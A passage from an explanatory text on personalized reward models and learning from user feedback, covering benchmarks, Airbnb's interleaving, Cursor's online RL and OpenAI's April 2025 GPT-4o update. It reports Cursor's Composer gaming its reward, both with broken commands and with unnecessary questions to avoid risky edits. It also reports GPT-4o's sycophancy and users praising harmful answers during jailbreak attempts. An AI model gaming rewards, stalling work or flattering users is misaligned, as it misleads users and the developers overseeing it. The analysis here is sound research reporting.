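2. Give every user the same starting weights, w_0. Adjust them with one step on the learning set, w_i = w_0 − α∇L_i(w_0), where L_i is the Bradley–Terry loss and α is the step size.
3. Calculate each user's loss on the checking set with the adjusted weights.
4. Multiply that loss by s((L_i − τ)/γ), where s is the logistic function, τ is a threshold and γ controls how sharply the multiplier changes. Users whom the model predicts badly count for more.
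5. Change w_0 and the shared functions to reduce the total.

The starting weights are therefore trained to work well after one adjustment, rather than to suit the average person without any. A new user's weights also start at w_0 and need only one or a few adjustments.

For example, suppose the shared functions are brevity and formality, and the starting weights are 0.4 and 0 because most people like short emails. If a new user picks D over C and the step size is 1, the weights become 0.4 and −0.5. The model then ranks D first, though the user has said nothing about length. A user with the opposite tastes would start with the same 0.4 weight on brevity, so if they picked C over D, the model would rank C first even though their favourite is A.

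### Gains over a pooled model

Random mistakes in someone's earlier answers can't help predict their later ones. So if a personalized model predicts new answers better than an equally well-trained pooled model, the people must differ in some lasting way, though the difference could be in what they ask about as well as what they like. These 2026 results use real people's judgements and show accuracy first for people in the training data and then for new users:

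| Test | Judgements per person | Pooled model | Personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | About 3 conversations | 64.3%, 64.2% | 65.3%, 65.2% |
| Reddit summaries, Cai and colleagues | 100, or 50 for new users | 67.8%, 67.8% | 69.6%, 69.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues | 100 for people in training | 63.2%, 64.3% | 70.7%, 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | 25, or 12 for new users | 80.3%, 78.1% | 83.0%, 81.0% |

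The personalized models did nearly as well for new users as for people in the training data, so a few answers seem to be enough for most of the available gain. But the gain is usually small. Part of the improvement that Cai and colleagues report comes from a newer underlying model. With the older model that most of the competing methods used, Meta Reward Modeling's overall accuracy was only 0.5 points higher than the pooled model's on PRISM and 1 point higher on Reddit.

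The gain on Reddit looks four times as large in the tests by Xu and colleagues, mainly because their pooled model did worse. It scored below a general reward model not trained on the Reddit data (64.5%), and its accuracy varied a lot between runs. Meta Reward Modeling scored about 70% in both papers. Another method, VPL, scored 67.6% in the other paper but 57.0% in the tests by Xu and colleagues, who ran it on GPT-2, a much older language model. Scores from different papers are therefore weak evidence of which method personalizes best unless the methods share an underlying model and a well-trained baseline.

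Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, also learns from responses that nobody has judged. It predicts whether each user would like them and adds the confident predictions to that user's training data. Unjudged responses are easy to collect, but if a confident prediction is wrong, training on it could reinforce the mistake.

Average accuracy can hide people for whom a model works badly. In one analysis of PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling was right only 38% of the time for the worst-served tenth of users, which is worse than guessing. This isn't good evidence that the model misjudges an unusual minority, because each person has few test comparisons and chance alone could produce a similar figure. If the model were right 65% of the time for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 37%.

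The gain on PRISM may also be small because the replies were too alike to reveal people's differences. Zhang and colleagues found that sets of four replies from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model for four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%. They then had GPT-4o play a person who always prefers traditional replies and trained a small Llama model on its choices with DPO. GPT-4o judged the trained model's replies more traditional than the original model's in 56% of comparisons after training on PRISM's replies, and in 81% after training on the diverse ones. Community Alignment uses diverse replies for this reason.

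### Benchmarks with constructed preferences

Personalization looks more effective in tests with simulated users. PerSPL beat a pooled model by about 7 points on one such test, PersonalLLM, and by about 8 on another, HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 defines each user by a set of weights on rated qualities of a response. This closely matches the structure that PerSPL assumes, but real people may not fit it.

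Other benchmarks construct the responses. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different user, along with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met these requirements and another that avoided them. No reward model tested picked the intended answer more than 76% of the time.

That model received no information about the users, so its score mostly measures how much their requirements overlap with what people generally want. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat worse overall, giving them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Adding the users' raw histories lowered accuracy. When another model first turned each history into a list of likely requirements, accuracy returned to the original score and often exceeded it.

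Ma and colleagues also checked whether reward models that score well on a benchmark lead to better personalized answers. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the language model. For older benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. But they compared only six reward models, so correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

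### Profiling and reinforcing existing views

A model of someone's preferences can reveal private facts about them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one, so a system that learns which reply a user prefers also learns something about their religion without asking about it. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with IDs and prohibited attempts to identify PRISM's participants, but they warn that privacy risks remain because the conversations are sensitive.

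Guessing people's preferences from their nationality would often be wrong, though it would avoid collecting some of this data. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people differed much more within countries than between them, at least on everyday requests. PRISM's model rankings varied by region, with one model falling seven places among participants in Asia, but they also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences may be noise.

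Personalization could also reinforce what people already believe. In one set of PRISM conversations, seven religious and seven non-religious participants ask whether God exists. A system that gave each participant the answer they would rate highest might tell both groups they were right. If it then stopped showing other answers, users' choices couldn't reveal a change of mind, which would lead to the same kind of lock-in as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

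Kirk and colleagues ask whether there should be limits on which preferences count, for instance when people want chatbots to act like humans despite evidence that this can harm them. They also recommend being open about disagreements before combining people's answers.

The survey suggests one possible limit on personalization, where a model adapts its tone and style to each person but applies the same factual standards to everyone. Participants gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100, with fairly little variation. They were much more divided on the importance of a model aligning with their values, which they rated 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. This limit would still leave moral and religious questions open, since facts alone can't settle them.

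Developers could also let users correct and delete their profiles. On contested questions, the system could sometimes include a reply from another perspective, as Community Alignment does. Showing that reply can increase regret because the user may like it less, but it also lets them choose something different.

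## Feedback from deployed systems

The people who judged replies for PRISM and Community Alignment did so because researchers paid them. People using a finished product click, edit, complain or leave for their own reasons, and the developer has to work out what they wanted. Each act has a usual interpretation, but something else could have caused it:

| What the user does | What the developer infers | What else could explain it |
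|---|---|---|
| Clicks a search result | They prefer it to the results they skipped | It was near the top or had a misleading title |
| Edits a draft | They prefer the edited version | They had new facts or changed their plans |
| Accepts a code suggestion | They wanted that code | They plan to rewrite it, or didn't read it |
| Repeats or rephrases a request | The reply missed the point | Their first request was unclear |
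| Complains | The reply was bad | They have thought of a new requirement |
| Gives a thumbs up | The reply was good | It flattered them |
| Moves on without comment | They were satisfied | They gave up |

### Using clicks to compare two rankings

Interleaving merges two rankings of search results into one list and records whose results people choose. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, describe how the accommodation website Airbnb uses it to compare ranking programs:

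1. Flip a coin to decide which ranker goes first.
2. Take the highest listing from each ranker that isn't yet in the merged list. If the two differ, add both in the order the coin decided, and record which ranker each came from. If they are the same, add the listing once and credit neither ranker.
3. Repeat until the merged list is full.
4. When a user books a listing, give its ranker a win. Count each user as preferring the ranker with more wins.

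Suppose one ranker lists a, b, c, d, e and the other lists b, c, a, f, g. If the first ranker goes first, the merged list is a, b, c, d, f. A booking of b counts as a win for the second ranker, while a booking of c counts for neither. People who favour listings near the top help both rankers equally on average, because the coin decides whose listing comes first in each pair.

The usual alternative to interleaving is an A/B test, which shows each ranker to a different group of users and compares their booking rates. Airbnb's users typically travel only twice a year, so these tests take weeks. Interleaving is faster because each user chooses among listings from both rankers, which removes much of the noise from differences between people. Zhang and colleagues found that it needed about one-fiftieth of the traffic. In 29 cases with results from both methods, the two agreed on the better ranker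 82% of the time, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.6. A/B tests are noisy too, so interleaving wasn't necessarily wrong when the two disagreed.

Other companies have had similar results. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* reports that interleaving was 60 times as sensitive as A/B tests across ten experiments, and that the results of the two methods were highly correlated. An earlier study, *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (2012), used data from two commercial search engines and a search system for scientific papers.

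One of the disagreements at Airbnb shows that comparing options can change what people choose. A new ranker moved some listings up to serve a goal other than bookings. In the A/B test, where each user saw only one ranker's list, the booking rate didn't change. When the new ranker's results were interleaved with the old ranker's, the new ranker clearly lost, because its listings looked worse beside the old ranker's more attractive ones.

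Interleaving can also pick the wrong ranker. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) proves this for three common versions of the method, however much data they receive. Airbnb's procedure can fail in a similar way. Suppose one ranker lists a, b, c, d and the other lists b, c, d, a. The merged list starts with a and b in either order, then adds c and d without crediting either ranker. If 90% of users want c or d and the rest want a, the first ranker gets all the credit, even though the second serves the 90% slightly better by placing c and d one position higher.

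Zhang and colleagues argue that such small shifts hardly matter. A related measure correlated only slightly better with A/B tests when it ignored shifts of up to two positions instead of one (0.66 versus 0.64). Like pooled comparisons, interleaving doesn't account for how strongly each user feels.

### Complaints, corrections and praise

Chatbot conversations contain few clicks, but users often respond to what the chatbot wrote. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the users' messages in 109 conversations from two public collections. More than half of the later messages contained feedback, mostly rephrased requests, corrections and requests for clarification. Praise was rare. GPT-4o-mini detected only 36% of this feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

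Praise could also be misleading. In the collection where people were mainly testing models, requests that led to praise scored 0.18 out of 1 for quality, compared with 0.31 for random requests. Many came from users who were trying to make the model break its safety rules and praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. In the other collection, where people mostly used the chatbot for everyday tasks, requests that led to praise were slightly better than average.

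Responses like these can still teach a model a lot when the user has a clear goal. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) recruited people on Mechanical Turk to play a game with a language model that can also process images. Both saw ten abstract shapes, and the person had to describe three to five of them so that the model would select exactly those. After each round of about 330 games, the researchers used the original version of the model to classify whether each message approved of the previous selection. Moving on to the next shape counted as approval. They then trained the current model to repeat the approved selections.

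Over six rounds, the share of games completed successfully rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers retested the untrained model at the end, it succeeded in only 33% of games, so the improvement didn't come from people getting better at the game. Pairs of human players always succeeded. Results were worse when the model was also trained on disapproved selections. Chen and colleagues point out that there are many possible selections, so knowing that one is wrong reveals little about which is right. Coactive feedback avoids this problem because the user supplies a better option.

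In this game, a player's decision to move on was unusually informative, because players couldn't win without correcting the model's mistakes. The researchers also chose the target shapes, so the model learned to understand people's descriptions rather than their tastes.

### Why complaints sometimes fail to improve a model

Liu and colleagues got mixed results from ordinary conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, using either the complaint or only the original request. They then trained smaller models on 20,000 of the rewrites. For one model, Vicuna-7B, including the complaints raised its score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86, but on a set of longer, harder requests it lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4, which was below the untrained model's 26.0.

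One possible reason is that a complaint can add a requirement that the original request didn't contain. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model that learned to answer every pasta request with a vegan recipe would disappoint most people. The researchers used a language model to sort real complaints and corrections, and it classified only 48% as applying to everyone who asks the same question. They left out the rest, but a system that serves one person would need to learn from those complaints and corrections.

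Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that feedback looks less useful than it is because AI judges miss the problems it fixes. They planted four kinds of error in 500 good answers, one at a time, to make 2,000 flawed ones. One kind leaves out an essential detail, such as the condition that limits a database command to deleting only inactive users' accounts. A large model and a small one then revised the flawed answers, with and without feedback. The models also revised 1,000 answers that real users had criticized. The last column covers cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem:

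| Model and problem | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Small model, planted errors | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Large model, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small model, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The results for planted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints because the researchers knew what was wrong. They used another AI model to judge whether each revision had fixed the problem. Its judgments agreed well with human checks for planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly for real complaints (0.24). For real complaints, a "fix" also meant doing what the user had asked, which is easier for a model that has been given the complaint.

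In another test, the large model acted as the judge. It chose the corrected answer 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error without feedback, but only 72% of the time when it couldn't. AI judges may therefore be a poor substitute for users on the problems where the model most needs help.

### Mouse movements and gaze

Few users give explicit ratings; *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3%. The paper tested whether a system could instead learn preferences from how people read. Fifty-nine people asked chatbots questions while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. A model that used only the text correctly predicted which of two replies people chose 55% of the time, and adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%.

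The true improvement is probably smaller, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. Mouse data were most useful for long replies, which people have to scroll through. Scrolling further may mean that someone likes a reply, or that they are still looking for an answer.

### Training on accepted code

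Code editors get a clearer signal, because programmers press a key to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company Cursor trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns

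0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should show it only if p is above 25%. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor can release a new version and collect enough data for the next training step within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same amount of use. The benefit was therefore fewer unwanted suggestions. The acceptance rate doesn't measure whether the code worked.

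One way to evaluate a coding assistant is to measure how much of its suggested code programmers keep. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that with a new model for its assistant, Copilot, programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%. The new model also generated text three times as fast, so some of the gain may have come from suggestions arriving sooner.

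Cursor also trains Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to code, on users' responses to its work. According to daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor releases a new version every five hours. The training made edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

Composer also found ways to game the reward. The training data left out attempts with broken commands, so Composer could avoid a penalty by issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor started counting broken commands as failures, and changed the reward again after noticing the effect on how often Composer edited code. A question can be worth interrupting the user for, but this reward didn't account for the interruption.

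### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Even if people only slightly prefer flattery, adding such a reward can change which answer wins. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the other rewards and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.82 if ratings have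 a weight of 20%, but loses by 0.84 to 0.80 if they have a weight of 40%.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and a small A/B test suggested users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release tests measured it. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. If people reward flattery, these metrics will favour a flattering model for the same reason that training did.

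OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

We know that OpenAI added the ratings reward and that the updated model was more sycophantic, but we can only infer that the ratings helped cause the change. In its first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its later report, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have contributed together, and said it believed they had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. It said the ratings had probably amplified the problem. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was common. Semafor's *ChatGPT's latest model 'noticeably more sycophantic'*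 (2025) focused on the thumbs buttons alone. OpenAI could have tested that explanation by training the same model without the ratings reward, but neither of its reports mentions such an experiment.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over bad behaviour even if users seemed to like the model. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI still tracked how often people came back, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

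OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic. According to company figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the score on a sycophancy test fell from 0.145 to 0.052, and sycophancy in early A/B tests fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. These figures show that a developer can reduce a problem it measures directly, but not how much of the improvement came from using ratings differently.

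### Who responds, and what silence means

People who rate replies may differ from those who don't. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 900 of its 1,000 users. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the chatbot will get 9 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. Its approval rate will be 47%, even though 90% of users are satisfied, and collecting more ratings in the same way won't change this. The bias can cancel out when a developer compares two versions, but only if both versions lead the same kinds of people to leave ratings. Asking a random sample of users would help, although some won't answer. Chang and colleagues also cite evidence that frequent requests for feedback lower satisfaction.

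Silence can be even harder to interpret. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's replies are good and satisfied users never complain. If every dissatisfied user complained, silence would always mean approval. But if only 20% of them complained, 94% of users would stay silent, and silence would raise the estimated chance that a reply was good only from 70% to 74%. A system that treated silence as approval would learn to repeat many bad replies.

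Logs also contain no responses to options the system never showed, but showing a few of them at random helps. If an email assistant shows formal drafts 1% of the time and the developer wants to know what would happen if it showed them 50% of the time, each response to a formal draft should count 50 times. This correction, called inverse propensity weighting, removes the bias. However, a single careless click on a formal draft also counts 50 times, and Zhang and colleagues note that the estimates are often very noisy.

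### Approval now and benefit later

Most of this feedback arrives within seconds or minutes, before the user knows how things turned out. A programmer may accept code that fails a week later, and someone may thank a chatbot for encouraging a decision they come to regret. Measuring how much code people keep allows more time for problems to appear, but bad code can remain because nobody checks it.

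Return visits cover a longer period, but people may come back because a chatbot is useful or because they have become dependent on it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates by A/B test implicitly optimizes for retention. This could happen even if no model is trained on return visits, because a developer who tests ten versions and keeps the one that brings the most people back will favour whatever causes them to return.

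A better test would be to randomly assign people to one of two versions of a chatbot and ask them a month later whether its advice had helped. The developer could also check outcomes that don't depend on users' opinions, such as whether their code still worked or they had finished the task. Opinions alone wouldn't be enough, because a month of conversations might have changed what users approve of.
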